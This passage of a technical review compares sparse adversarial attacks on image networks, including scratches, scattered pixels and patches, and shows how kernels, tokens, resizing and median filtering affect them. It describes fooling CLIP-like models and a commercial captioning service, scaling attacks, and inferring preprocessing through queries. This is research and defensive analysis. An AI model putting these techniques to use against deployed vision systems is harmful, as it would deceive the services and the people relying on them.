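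The two papers also count queries differently. Giulivi and colleagues average over successful attacks only, which makes an attack look fast if it fails on all the difficult images. At 50 pixels, they report a mean of 866 queries for the curve and 1,899 for scattered pixels. If every failure counts as 10,000 queries, the means become about 4,900 for the curve and 3,200 for scattered pixels, so scattered pixels need fewer queries.

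The same correction applies to their comparison with the patch. They compare a mean of 302 queries for three curves with a mean of 2,808 for the patch, but only the patch figure includes failures. Counting failures for the curves as well raises the mean to about 500, so the patch needs about six times as many queries as the curves, rather than nine.

### Straight lines and curves

Jere and colleagues compared straight and curved scratches in five settings. Three were in what they call the network domain, where the attacker could set pixels to values outside the range of a real image, such as a red value of 3 where the maximum is 1. No ordinary image file or camera can produce such an input, so these attacks belong to a separate threat model.

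Some scratches could move during the search. Others stayed in a randomly chosen place while the search changed the colour of each pixel separately. The results for these fixed scratches cover ten placements per image. All the networks are ResNet-50, and all the attacks are targeted except those on ImageNet with a normal range of values.

| Setting | Scratches | Curves: success | Curves: queries | Curves: coverage | Lines: success | Lines: queries | Lines: coverage |
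|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal range, movable | 1 | 66.3% | 711 | 4.13% | 61.1% | 456 | 2.64% |
| | 2 | 86.5% | 1,140 | 5.95% | 75.4% | 581 | 4.96% |
| | 3 | 92.1% | 899 | 7.48% | 83.3% | 490 | 6.82% |
| ImageNet, normal range, movable | 2 | 70% | 30,472 | 0.7% | 33% | 32,198 | 0.56% |
| | 3 | 73% | 21,988 | 1.3% | 42% | 25,499 | 0.9% |
| ImageNet, unrestricted values, fixed | 1 | 53.8% | 31,718 | 0.46% | 44.0% | 34,623 | 0.56% |
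| | 2 | 86.4% | 25,747 | 0.84% | 80.5% | 30,776 | 0.99% |
| | 3 | 96.7% | 16,838 | 1.24% | 92.4% | 23,826 | 1.42% |
| | 4 | 98.8% | 11,640 | 1.65% | 96.4% | 18,848 | 1.86% |
| CIFAR-10, unrestricted values, fixed | 1 | 77.8% | 2,697 | 2.97% | 54.9% | 3,133 | 3.28% |
| | 2 | 93.1% | 2,089 | 4.21% | 76.8% | 3,207 | 3.96% |
| | 3 | 96.0% | 2,000 | 4.54% | 83.8% | 2,829 | 4.30% |
| | 4 | 97.2% | 1,915 | 4.69% | 90.7% | 2,622 | 4.40% |
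| CIFAR-10, unrestricted values, movable | 1 | 52.2% | 1,578 | 4.15% | 63.5% | 350 | 1.98% |
| | 2 | 68.3% | 886 | 6.57% | 68.5% | 410 | 3.94% |
| | 3 | 75.8% | 940 | 8.62% | 72.2% | 1,340 | 5.1% |

Curves lead in the first four settings. In the last, a single straight line is 11 points ahead of a single curve while changing less than half as many pixels, two lines are level with two curves, and three lines are slightly behind three curves. Since the curves in that setting change at least 65% more pixels than the lines, lines are more effective per pixel.

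In the first setting, most of the difference between straight lines and curves may come from coverage. Two straight lines covered 4.96% of the image and succeeded 75.4% of the time. Interpolating between the results for one curve and two curves gives a success rate of about 75.5% at the same coverage. With three lines, the same calculation leaves curves about six points ahead. This check is rough because it compares different numbers of scratches.

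The fixed scratches on ImageNet are better evidence for curves, which succeeded more often while covering less of the image. The same is true of a single fixed scratch on CIFAR-10, where the curve's success rate was 23 points higher. But Jere and colleagues averaged the coverage of fixed scratches over successful attacks only, so those averages may not match the coverage of all the scratches they tried.

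The result for two straight lines on ImageNet is uncertain because the paper's table lists 33%, while its text gives 60% in one place and 30% in another. Depending on which figure is correct, two curves outperform two straight lines by 10 to 40 points.

Giulivi and colleagues later found a much smaller difference between straight lines and curves on ImageNet. Three straight lines succeeded on 96.3% of the images and three simple curves on 97.9%, both with a limit of 133 pixels per scratch. More complicated curves did no better. The paper gives no average length for the straight lines, so they may have changed fewer pixels than the curves.

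### What unrestricted values change

The abstract of the paper by Jere and colleagues reports success rates of 98.77% on ImageNet and 97.20% on CIFAR-10. Both come from four fixed curves with unrestricted pixel values. The curves cover less than 5% of the image, as the abstract says, but the altered inputs need not be valid images. With values kept in the normal range, the best targeted success rate on CIFAR-10 was 92.1%, and the attack covered 7.5% of the image.

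Without a limit on colour values, the success rate of movable curves on CIFAR-10 fell from 66.3% to 52.2% for one scratch and from 92.1% to 75.8% for three. A perfect search would do at least as well without the limit. Jere and colleagues suspect that the larger search space caused the drop. If so, these rates reflect how well the search worked more than how many pixels a scratch needs.

The search had a similar effect in the two scratch papers on ImageNet. In the earlier paper, three movable curves with normal colours covered 1.3% of the image, about 650 pixels, and succeeded 73% of the time. In the later one, three curves averaging 332 pixels succeeded 97.9% of the time. The later attack searched for curves that reduced the correct label's lead, while the earlier one searched for curves that made the network's probabilities as even as possible, which doesn't directly reward a change of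 label. A better objective and search method can reduce the number of pixels needed by more than a change from lines to curves does.

### One curve against one pixel

Jere and colleagues compared a scratch with the one-pixel attack on a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10. A scratch made of a single curve succeeded 75.8% of the time within 2,500 queries. They report a 5.6% success rate for the one-pixel attack, which was allowed up to 20,000 queries.

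The curve covered 3.78% of the image, or about 39 pixels. The comparison therefore shows that changing 39 pixels works better than changing one, but not that a curve is a better shape. The success rate also depends on whether the attack is targeted. On VGG16, Su and colleagues measured rates of 6.0% for targeted attacks and 31.4% for untargeted ones, and the 5.6% is close to the targeted rate.

A fair test would give the competing attack 39 scattered pixels and the same target labels. In the closest result, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan reached 98.0% success on VGG with about 30 pixels, but they counted any wrong label as a success. Jere and colleagues report that their scratches succeeded on all images on AlexNet within 50,000 queries, compared with 16.04% for one pixel, but they don't state how much of the image the scratches covered.

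### Results across the studies

In the table below, rows with the same letter can be compared because they share a study, a data set, a goal and, for black-box attacks, a query limit, except in group C, where the scattered attack had twice as many queries. Comparing a white-box row with the black-box row above it gives a minimum for how many solutions the black-box search missed. Differences between groups can come from the model, the images or the search as easily as from the shape. Where a cell has two success rates, the first is for VGG and the second for ResNet-50.

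| Group | Study and data | Shape | Pixels | Share of image | Access | Goal | Query limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Su and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | One pixel | 1 | 0.098% | Black-box | Untargeted | about 40,000 | 22.6 to 35.2% on three networks |
| B | Croce and colleagues, ImageNet | Scattered | 50 | 0.10% | Black-box | Untargeted | 10,000 | 97.6%, 94.6% |
| B | | Scattered | 150 | 0.30% | Black-box | Untargeted | 10,000 | 100%, 100% |
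| B | | Patch | 400 | 0.80% | Black-box | Untargeted | 10,000 | 87.8%, 79.5% |
| B | | Patch | 400 | 0.80% | White-box | Untargeted | none | 98.3%, 82.2% |
| B | | Frame | 1,776 | 3.5% | Black-box | Untargeted | 10,000 | 90.2%, 94.0% |
| B | | Frame | 1,776 | 3.5% | White-box | Untargeted | none | 100%, 100% |
| C | Croce and colleagues, ImageNet | Scattered | 150 | 0.30% | Black-box | Targeted | 100,000 | 98.2%, 95.6% |
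| C | | Patch | 1,600 | 3.2% | Black-box | Targeted | 50,000 | 72.7%, 55.6% |
| C | | Patch | 1,600 | 3.2% | White-box | Targeted | none | 99.4%, 94.8% |
| C | | Frame | 2,652 | 5.3% | Black-box | Targeted | 50,000 | 65.7%, 88.0% |
| C | | Frame | 2,652 | 5.3% | White-box | Targeted | none | 100%, 100% |
| D | Giulivi and colleagues, ImageNet | Scattered | 50 | 0.10% | Black-box | Untargeted | 10,000 | 83.9% on ResNet-50 |
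| D | | One curve | up to 50 | 0.10% | Black-box | Untargeted | 10,000 | 55.8% on ResNet-50 |
| D | | Three curves | 332 on average | 0.66% | Black-box | Untargeted | 10,000 | 97.9% on ResNet-50 |
| D | | Scattered | 400 | 0.80% | Black-box | Untargeted | 10,000 | 99.9% on ResNet-50 |
| E | Jere and colleagues, CIFAR-10, normal range | One curve | about 42 | 4.1% | Black-box | Targeted | 2,500 | 66.3% on ResNet-50 |
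| E | | One straight line | about 27 | 2.6% | Black-box | Targeted | 2,500 | 61.1% on ResNet-50 |
| F | Jere and colleagues, ImageNet, unrestricted values | Four curves | about 830 | 1.7% | Black-box | Targeted | 160,000 | 98.8% on ResNet-50 |
| F | | Four straight lines | about 930 | 1.9% | Black-box | Targeted | 160,000 | 96.4% on ResNet-50 |

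## Why would a network be more sensitive to one shape than another?

Scattered pixels can form any contiguous shape, including a line or a patch, so their lead on CLIP, GroupViT, ResNet-50 and VAN-base is unsurprising, though its size may need explaining. The patch's lead on ALIGN is surprising. Botocan and colleagues attribute these differences to how each network processes its input. ALIGN uses small kernels, CLIP uses tokens, and VAN-base uses kernels with gaps.

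### Pixels under a 3 by 3 kernel

A 3 by 3 kernel covers a window of nine pixels at each position. If the kernel moves one pixel at a time (a stride of 1), every pixel away from the border lies in nine windows. Sixteen such pixels, if changed, are therefore counted 16 × 9 = 144 times across all windows, however they are arranged. Their shape affects only how many of them fall in each window.

| 16 changed pixels | Windows touched | Most changed pixels in one window | Windows changed entirely |
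|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated pixels | 144 | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 84 | 3 | 0 |
| Row segment | 54 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 × 4 patch | 36 | 9 | 4 |

Isolated pixels change many of the layer's outputs a little, while a patch changes few outputs but can change some of them a lot. For example, suppose every weight in the 3×3 kernel is +1 or −1 and the attacker can change each pixel by 1. An isolated pixel then changes each output it reaches by 1, while changing all nine pixels in a window can change that window's output by 9.

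To get the full 9, the attacker needs colours that match the signs of the weights. If the weights add up to zero, as in an edge-detecting kernel, adding the same amount to every pixel in the patch does not change the output of its four complete windows.

Shape also affects how many layers it takes before a single output can depend on all the changed pixels. After n layers of this kind, each output depends on a square 2n + 1 pixels wide. Some outputs depend on the whole of a 4 by 4 patch after two layers, but none depends on the whole of a 16-pixel row segment until the eighth. Two pixels at opposite sides of the image need far more layers, though real networks reduce the number by shrinking the grid.

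### When the kernel skips positions

With a stride of 2, the kernel is applied at only a quarter of the positions, so the average number of windows each shape touches also falls to a quarter. Isolated pixels together touch 36 windows on average, a row segment touches 13.5, and a patch touches 9 and changes every pixel in one of them.

The number of windows that thin shapes touch now depends on their position. A pixel belongs to one, two or four windows, depending on whether its row and column are odd or even, so 16 isolated pixels can touch from 16 to 64 windows. A row segment touches 9 or 18. A 4 by 4 patch always fills exactly one window, a 3 by 3 patch fills one in only a quarter of its possible positions, and a 2 by 2 patch never fills one.

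### Why some attacks change squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use a similar count to choose the steps of a random search. Their attack may change every pixel, but no colour value by more than ε. Each step alters a small region of the current perturbation. To decide what shape this region should have, they consider a kernel of s by s unknown weights and a step that changes k pixels by at most ε each. The output for any window then changes by at most

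> ε × (sum of the absolute weights that lie over changed pixels)

This limit is highest when the whole window has changed, so they look for the shape that contains the most complete windows. Their Proposition 3 covers all shapes built from upright rectangles with a total of k pixels, where k is at least s². The largest possible number of complete windows is

> N* = (a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) + max(r − s + 1, 0)
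>
> where a = √k rounded down, b = k/a rounded down, and r = k − ab

A square or near-square shape reaches this number. For 16 pixels and a 3 by 3 kernel, a = b = 4 and r = 0, which gives the four windows in the table. With 19 pixels, the three extra pixels can sit in a row against one side of the square and complete a fifth window. With 100 pixels, a 10 by 10 square contains 64 complete windows, a 5 by 20 rectangle contains 54, and a row segment contains none.

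The proposition counts the windows where a large change is possible, but it doesn't show that the change happens or that later layers react to it. It also concerns update steps under an l-infinity limit, not a pixel budget. Under that limit, the perturbation covers the whole image after many steps, so it reaches every window. An attacker limited to 16 pixels has to choose between spreading them over many windows and concentrating them in a few.

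An experiment on ResNet-50 with 1,000 images supports using squares as steps. When each step made the same change throughout each colour channel, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels. All three versions succeeded on every image, so the shape affected only the number of queries. Part of the advantage of squares came from the uniform colour, since squares with a random sign for each colour value needed 153 queries.

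ResNet-50 is also one of the networks on which 16 scattered pixels succeed more often than a 16-pixel patch. The shape that works best as a step in a full-image attack is evidently not always the best when an attack can change only a few pixels, even on the same type of network.

### Pixels in a grid of tokens

CLIP's vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 image into 49 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels. One random pixel misses a given token with probability 48/49, so 16 random pixels all miss it with probability (48/49)¹⁶ = 0.72. On average, the 16 pixels touch 49 × (1 − 0.72), or about 13.8, tokens.

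A row segment touches one token, plus another for each boundary it crosses. It crosses each of the six vertical boundaries from 15 of its 209 possible starting columns, so it touches 1 + 6 × 15/209 = 1.4 tokens on average. A patch can cross boundaries in both directions, but it is only four pixels wide, so it touches (1 + 6 × 3/221)² = 1.2 tokens on average.

AltCLIP uses tokens of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 256 of them.

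| 16 changed pixels, placed at random | Tokens touched, 32-pixel tokens | Tokens touched, 14-pixel tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 13.8 of 49 | 15.5 of 256 |
| Diagonal | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Row segment | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 × 4 patch | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The two models differ even more in how much of a token a patch changes. A 16-pixel patch that lies inside one token changes 1.6% of that token's pixels in CLIP and 8.2% in AltCLIP.

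### Does the 3 by 3 kernel explain ALIGN?

ALIGN's image network is an EfficientNet, a type of CNN with many 3 by 3 kernels. Botocan and colleagues note that the success rate of targeted patches rose steeply between 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 pixels, then levelled off. They suggest that the success rate increases most when the patch reaches the size of the kernel.

However, a 3 by 3 patch also has five more pixels than a 2 by 2 patch, and extra pixels help in any shape. Increasing the number of scattered pixels from four to nine, which doesn't fill a kernel, raised their success rate by 7 points, compared with 13 for the patch. Filling the kernel could therefore account for only the remaining difference of six images out of 100.

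The levelling off is also hard to predict from kernel size alone, because the number of complete windows a patch can contain depends on the stride. The first convolution in the standard EfficientNet has a stride of 2, so a 2 by 2 patch can contain no complete window, and a 3 by 3 or 4 by 4 patch can contain at most one. This fits the observed pattern better than a stride of 1, where going from a 3 by 3 to a 4 by 4 patch would raise the number from one to four and success might be expected to keep climbing. The kernel explanation is therefore plausible, but it rests on three patch sizes and one network, and many of EfficientNet's later kernels are 5 by 5.

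They also argue that altered information spreads into the rest of the network through max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each block. But the standard EfficientNet has no max-pooling layers between its convolutions. It shrinks the grid with strided convolutions and averages what remains at the end, so max-pooling can't be the reason for ALIGN's weakness to patches. ResNet-50 does have a max-pooling layer, directly after its first convolution, yet scattered pixels worked better than patches there.

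Botocan and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could infer a model's kernel size from the success rates of different patches. That would work only if the jump in success rate moved when the kernel size changed, and they tested only one kernel size.

### Do gaps in the kernel explain VAN-base?

VAN-base was the hardest model to attack, and Botocan and colleagues suggest that its dilated convolutions, which have gaps in their kernels, protect it against contiguous shapes. The geometry supports the idea, because dilation makes a patch's effect on the kernel's outputs more like that of scattered pixels. If a 3 by 3 kernel skips two pixels between neighbouring positions, a 4 by 4 patch touches 100 windows instead of 36, and each window contains at most four changed pixels instead of nine.

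Their results fit this explanation less well. Gaps should make no difference to pixels that are already far apart, but the best targeted success rate for scattered pixels was also much lower on VAN-base (at most 25%) than on ResNet-50 (45%). And if dilation protected specifically against contiguous shapes, scattered pixels should have a larger lead on VAN-base. Their lead was under two percentage points there and about five on ResNet-50, although low success rates leave less room for a difference.

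The released VAN models also begin with an ordinary 7 by 7 kernel that moves four pixels at a time. The dilated kernels come later, on a coarser grid where the whole patch covers only four to nine positions. Something else about VAN-base probably accounts for most of its robustness.

### Do tokens explain CLIP?

Botocan and colleagues argue that scattered pixels work well on transformers because they disturb more tokens at once, and that patches come second because a patch puts more altered information into a single token. Without a rule for weighing the number of tokens disturbed against how much each one is altered, this explanation could fit almost any ranking.

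The number of tokens a shape touches does not by itself predict how well contiguous shapes perform. On AltCLIP, a diagonal touches more than twice as many tokens as a patch, but patches outperformed all the thin shapes by 10 to 25 points. Scattered pixels also led on ResNet-50 and VAN-base, which have no tokens, so token count cannot explain their lead on those two models.

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this more directly by fixing the number of changed pixels and varying how many tokens they could occupy. It attacked DeiT-S, a transformer with 16×16-pixel tokens, and ResNet-50, using the same square divisions of the image for both. The attack had white-box access and could change pixels to any colour. The table gives robust accuracy on 2,500 ImageNet images, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

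| Squares the attack may use | DeiT-S, 0.05% changed | ResNet-50, 0.05% changed | DeiT-S, 0.5% changed | ResNet-50, 0.5% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 57.0% | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 66.0% | 48.0% | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 32 | 65.7% | 38.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| All 196 | 68.4% | 49.2% | 3.6% | 0.2% |

The smaller budget is equivalent to about 25 pixels, close to the 16 in the black-box experiment. Allowing the changes to spread over 32 squares instead of one lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 18.5 points and the transformer's by only 3.3. If scattered pixels worked mainly because they disturb many tokens, the transformer's accuracy should have fallen more.

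The attack missed some solutions, though. ResNet-50's accuracy rose again when the attack could use all 196 squares, even though every solution that fits in 32 squares was still available. A search that doesn't rely on gradients might find more scattered solutions on the transformer too.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the density of changes within a token decides which architecture is weaker. When the attack was limited to a single square, DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet-50 with 0.1% of the image changed (about 50 pixels) but less robust with 0.3% changed (about 150 pixels). The size of each colour change also matters. When the attack could change a whole square but move each colour value by at most 8/255, DeiT-S kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. At a limit of 128/255, DeiT-S kept 14.5% and ResNet-50 kept 24.6%.

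A 16-pixel patch in one of CLIP's large tokens is far below that density. Scattered pixels may therefore do better than a patch on CLIP mainly because such a small patch is weak there, rather than because changing many tokens is especially harmful. This would also fit the results on AltCLIP, where the same patch fills five times as much of a token and does about as well as scattered pixels. Botocan and colleagues instead relate AltCLIP's behaviour to its greater depth and width. The two models differ in token size, depth, width and training, so their results can't separate the effects of these differences.

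### When an attacker rewrites a whole token

The evidence against transformers is stronger at high density. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained ResNet-50 with the same settings as DeiT-small, a transformer of similar size and accuracy. They used white-box attacks to optimise patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each covering exactly one token.

| Patches (256 pixels each) | DeiT-small: success | ResNet-50: success |
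|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 77.1% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.2% |

Matching the training was important. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, attack success rates ranged from 51.3% to 71.1% across ResNet-18 networks that differed only in how they normalised weights and activations, though their accuracy on unaltered images was nearly the same. The six models in the black-box comparison did not have matched training.

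Gu and colleagues trace the transformer's weakness to self-attention. For each token, self-attention scores every token, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. If 50 tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of 2%. If an attacker then raises one token's score by 4, its weight rises to 53%, leaving 47% for the other 49. *STRAP-ViT* calls this an "attention hijack", in which the attention of many tokens shifts to the one under the patch.

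Three results support this account. Dividing all scores by a constant before the softmax, which makes the weights more even, made the transformers more robust to patches. In the example, a divisor of 2 would reduce the attacked token's weight from 53% to 13%. Dividing an image into tokens doesn't by itself make a network vulnerable to patches. Gu and colleagues also attacked Mixer, which cuts the image into tokens but has no attention, and a single patch succeeded on only 31.4% of the images, about the same as on ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local groups of tokens, was also about as robust as the convolutional networks.

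The shift in attention seems to be partial, however. The pixel with the most influence on the output, as measured by gradients, lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-small, compared with 0.2% on ResNet-50. That is a large difference, but even on DeiT-small the most influential pixel was usually outside the patch.

The transformer's weakness was also specific to adversarial patches. When ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur covered 96 of the 196 tokens, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%. Patches found by blind guessing are closer to noise than to an optimised patch, which may be one reason they did well on ALIGN and poorly on GroupViT.

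### Alignment with the token grid

A patch of 16 by 16 pixels at a random position usually covers parts of four tokens instead of the whole of one. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches at such positions, the success rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% for aligned patches to 47.9%. The rate on ResNet-50 was 30.6%, so alignment accounts for less than half of the difference between the two networks.

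Moving a finished patch sideways without optimising it again is a different test, and it has a much larger effect. The table shows how often the patch still worked.

| Distance moved | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 16 pixels (one token) | 8.4% | 0.3% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Patches against both transformers and convolutional networks stopped working after moving by one pixel. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) cites this as evidence that patches against transformers must align exactly with the tokens, but the effect is not specific to transformers. The transformers differed in that some patches against them worked again after moving by a whole token, because the same pixels then filled another token in the same arrangement.

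Alignment with the token grid should matter less for the smallest patches. About 84% of the possible positions for a 4 by 4 patch lie entirely inside one of CLIP's 32-pixel tokens, and about 63% lie inside one of AltCLIP's 14-pixel tokens. An attacker who searches over positions can also find effective ones without knowing where the grid is.

On ResNet-18, a convolutional network, patches near the centre of the image were the most successful, while on DeiT-tiny, a transformer, all positions worked about equally well. The ResNet pattern persisted when Gu and colleagues used only images whose main object was in a corner. They suggest this is because central pixels influence more of a convolutional network's later outputs. Searching for good positions therefore probably helps more against a convolutional network.

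### Black-box attacks with larger areas

We can use the black-box results of Gupta and colleagues to check roughly whether spreading a perturbation out helps more against transformers. The table compares their thin strokes with a single patch found by random search, both covering about 1% of the image, with 10,000 queries. The patch results are those they took from the literature, not those from their rerun.

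| Network | Strokes, untargeted | Patch, untargeted | Strokes, targeted | Patch, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 92.8% | 88.2% | 31.8% | 10.8% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 100% | 92.4% | 71.8% | 16.6% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 95.8% | 86.2% | 69.6% | 9.2% |

In the targeted attacks, strokes lead by 60 points on the transformer, 55 on VGG-16 and 21 on ResNet-50. The lead differs far more between the two convolutional networks than between VGG-16 and the transformer, so whether a network is convolutional or a transformer is a poor predictor of which shape will work.

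Transformers also differ in how sensitive they are to the same shape. Hu and colleagues applied their X-shaped perturbation to four image-text models with vision transformers, and accuracy fell by 34 to 67 points. Two of the models use the same type of transformer with 14-pixel tokens but were trained on different data, and their accuracy fell by 37 and 52 points. The attack optimises each perturbation on a substitute model, so some of this variation may reflect how similar the substitute was to each target.

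Newer work has not settled the question. *Vision Transformers* (2025) shows that patches designed for convolutional object detectors can also fool transformer classifiers, but it leaves the effects of patch area and position to future research.

### An experiment that could isolate the cause

None of the black-box comparisons changes one part of a network while keeping the rest the same. Two useful tests would require no new training, because the blind attacks of Botocan and colleagues already draw 30,000 random patches per image.

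On ALIGN, about 7,500 of the random 3 by 3 patches fill a window in the first layer, and the other 22,500 don't. The two groups have the same shape, number of pixels and images, and differ only in whether the patches start on odd or even rows and columns. If filling a window matters at that layer, the 7,500 should change the label more often. On CLIP, about 4,700 of the random 4 by 4 patches cross a token boundary. These should succeed more often than the rest if touching more tokens helps, and less often if density within a token matters more.

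A third test on CLIP could compare a 4 by 4 patch with 16 scattered pixels inside the same token. The two have equal breadth and density, so the token explanation predicts similar success rates. If the patch succeeded clearly more often, that would mean adjacency matters for some other reason.

Testing the effect of architecture would require training several versions of the same network. Versions of a convolutional network could have a first kernel of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 pixels, and versions of a transformer could have tokens of 16 or 32 pixels, all with the same data and training settings. The attacker would then try every patch size from 2 by 2 to 8 by 8 pixels, and the same number of scattered pixels as in each patch. If kernel size explains the jump on ALIGN, the jump should move to 5 by 5 and then to 7 by 7 as the kernel grows, while the curve for scattered pixels should stay smooth.

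Such a study would also need at least two search methods for each shape and the same set of more than 100 images for every network. If two shapes have different outcomes on 15% of the images, the study would need about 470 images for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between their success rates.

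## What changes when the image is resized, filtered, printed or looked at?

The pixel counts for patches and scattered pixels in the 16-pixel experiment refer to the image that enters the network, after resizing and cropping. An attacker who can only submit a photograph or put something in front of a camera has less control over those pixels. Averaging and filtering weaken isolated pixels and thin lines more than patches, although some common resizing methods don't average pixels.

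### The photograph and the network's input

A photograph from a phone may be 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, while CLIP takes 224 by 224. Software crops the photograph to a square and shrinks it, so each input pixel stands for about 179 pixels of the original.

Botocan and colleagues changed pixels after the image had been shrunk, so that preprocessing wouldn't affect the comparison. If they had changed the original photograph, a changed pixel could have affected ALIGN's input more than CLIP's. ImageNet photographs also vary in size, so 16 pixels would have been a different share of each one.

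Changing the image after preprocessing requires more access than changing the original photograph. Botocan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who changes the original doesn't need to know the preprocessing routine. They still consider their own setup realistic, because companies often offer models through an interface that accepts images of a fixed size. Their reasoning holds if the service passes the submitted pixels to the network unchanged. If the service first enlarges every image to 256 by 256 pixels and then crops it, interpolation will blur a single changed pixel into its neighbours.

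### Averaging blocks of four pixels

Suppose the software halves the width and height of an image by averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels. If all four pixels in a block have the value 100 and the attacker raises one to 255, the average becomes (255 + 100 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 138.75. The change of 155 shrinks to 38.75, a quarter of its size. If the attacker raises all four pixels to 255, the average is 255, so the change is still 155.

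The patch has to line up with the blocks. A 2 by 2 patch that sits one column off covers half of each of two blocks, so it changes two input pixels by half as much each. The table shows the same calculation for 16 pixels that all change by the same amount.

| 16 changed pixels in the photograph | Input pixels affected | Share of the change that survives in each |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated pixels | 16 | 25% |
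| Row segment, aligned with the blocks | 8 | 50% |
| Diagonal, aligned with the blocks | 8 | 50% |
| 4 × 4 patch, aligned with the blocks | 4 | 100% |
| 4 × 4 patch, one pixel off in both directions | 9 | 100% in one, 50% in four, 25% in four |

The total change is the same in every row, but the patch concentrates it in a few pixels. An attacker can't make up for the loss with stronger colours if the pixels are already at the limit of their range. The attacker would have to recolour 16 whole blocks, or 64 pixels of the photograph, to give 16 scattered input pixels an arbitrary colour. With the phone photograph, the attacker would have to recolour about 2,900 pixels, and changing a single pixel could move an input value by at most 1.4 of its 255 steps.

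### Resizers that skip pixels

Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) explain in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that most scaling algorithms use only a small fraction of the source pixels instead of averaging whole blocks. When the scaling factor is an odd whole number, OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect copy one pixel from each block and ignore the others. Area scaling, by contrast, gives every pixel the same weight, as in the 2 by 2 example.

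When a resizer that copies pixels shrinks an image by a factor of 3, it keeps one pixel in nine, so a changed pixel either survives in full or disappears. On average, 1.8 of 16 changed pixels survive, whatever their shape, but the risk of losing all 16 depends on the shape. With random placement, that risk is 15% for scattered pixels and 67% for a row segment, which disappears unless it lies in a row that the resizer reads. A 4 by 4 patch always keeps at least one pixel.

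An attacker who knows which pixels the resizer uses can replace the entire picture the network receives by changing only those pixels. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) hid a 299 by 299 image inside one of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, which requires changing at most 2.2% of the pixels if the resizer copies one pixel per block. The attack almost always worked on Inception, which takes 299 by 299 inputs, but almost never when the resizer used antialiasing, which mixes many neighbouring pixels into each output pixel. VGG, which takes a smaller input, almost never classified the result as the hidden image, though the attack did make the visible image harder to recognise.

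Cropping has a similar all-or-nothing effect. A centre crop from 256 to 224 pixels discards a margin 16 pixels wide, so a frame two or three pixels wide around the original image disappears. The same crop discards 23% of randomly scattered pixels.

### Attackers who don't know the preprocessing

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2022), Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini measured how much resizing hinders an attacker who doesn't know about it. They ran label-only attacks on a ResNet-18 and recorded the Euclidean length of the change needed to produce a wrong label. When the system shrank images from 1,024 to 224 pixels by copying single pixels, three untargeted attacks needed changes 4.4 to 4.6 times as long as without resizing.

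Changes to pixels that the resizer discards explain nearly all of this. The resizer uses only one pixel in 21, so an attack that spreads its changes evenly over all the pixels needs a total length √21 ≈ 4.6 times as large to have the same effect on the network. With other preprocessing, the increase was up to sevenfold.

However, the attacker can avoid most of the loss. Sitawarin and colleagues identified common preprocessing steps with only a few hundred queries, far fewer than the 30,000 per attack that Botocan and colleagues allow. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack then searches at the network's input size and, after succeeding, computes the smallest change to the original image that produces the same network input. Assuming access to the resized input is therefore less restrictive than it first appears.

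These experiments limited the perturbation's Euclidean length, not the number of changed pixels. An attack that changes only a few pixels in the resized image can require changing more pixels in the original photograph. Changing 16 pixels in the resized image requires changing 16 pixels in the original if the resizer copies pixels, but 16 blocks of pixels if it averages them.

Attackers can also fool a complete commercial service without identifying its preprocessing. Jere and colleagues drew three scratches on a photograph of an airliner and submitted it to Microsoft's image captioning service. Within 2,500 queries, they lowered the service's confidence in its caption from 0.87 to 0.25 and obtained captions such as "a group of people flying kites in the sky". Giulivi and colleagues repeated the attack in September 2021 and substantially changed the caption of one image in six attempts. Neither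 group tested enough images to estimate a success rate.

### What a median filter removes

A 3 by 3 median filter replaces each pixel with the middle of the nine values in its neighbourhood, separately for each colour channel. On a plain background, a changed value remains only if at least five of the nine pixels have it.

A 3×3 median filter removes an isolated changed pixel because only one of the nine values differs from the background. A line one pixel wide contributes three values. If the line is 255 and the background is 100, the fifth of the nine sorted values is 100, so the line disappears too. In the interior of a patch, all nine values belong to the patch, so the filter can't restore the background there.

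| Shape, in one colour on a plain background | Changed pixels | Pixels still changed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated pixels | 16 | 0 |
| Row segment or diagonal | 16 | 0 |
| 2 × 2 patch | 4 | 0 |
| 3 × 3 patch | 9 | 5 |
| 4 × 4 patch | 16 | 12 |
| 20 × 20 patch | 400 | 396 |

The larger patches lose only their corners, where the neighbourhood contains just four changed values. But if every pixel of a patch has its own colour, the filter also scrambles the pattern inside, which may make the attack fail. Lines can partly survive where two cross, because a neighbourhood there can contain five changed values.

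The filter also has to be applied at the right resolution. A line one pixel wide in the network's input is about 13 pixels wide in the phone photograph. A 3 by 3 filter applied before resizing would leave the line almost intact.

### Filter tests on scratches

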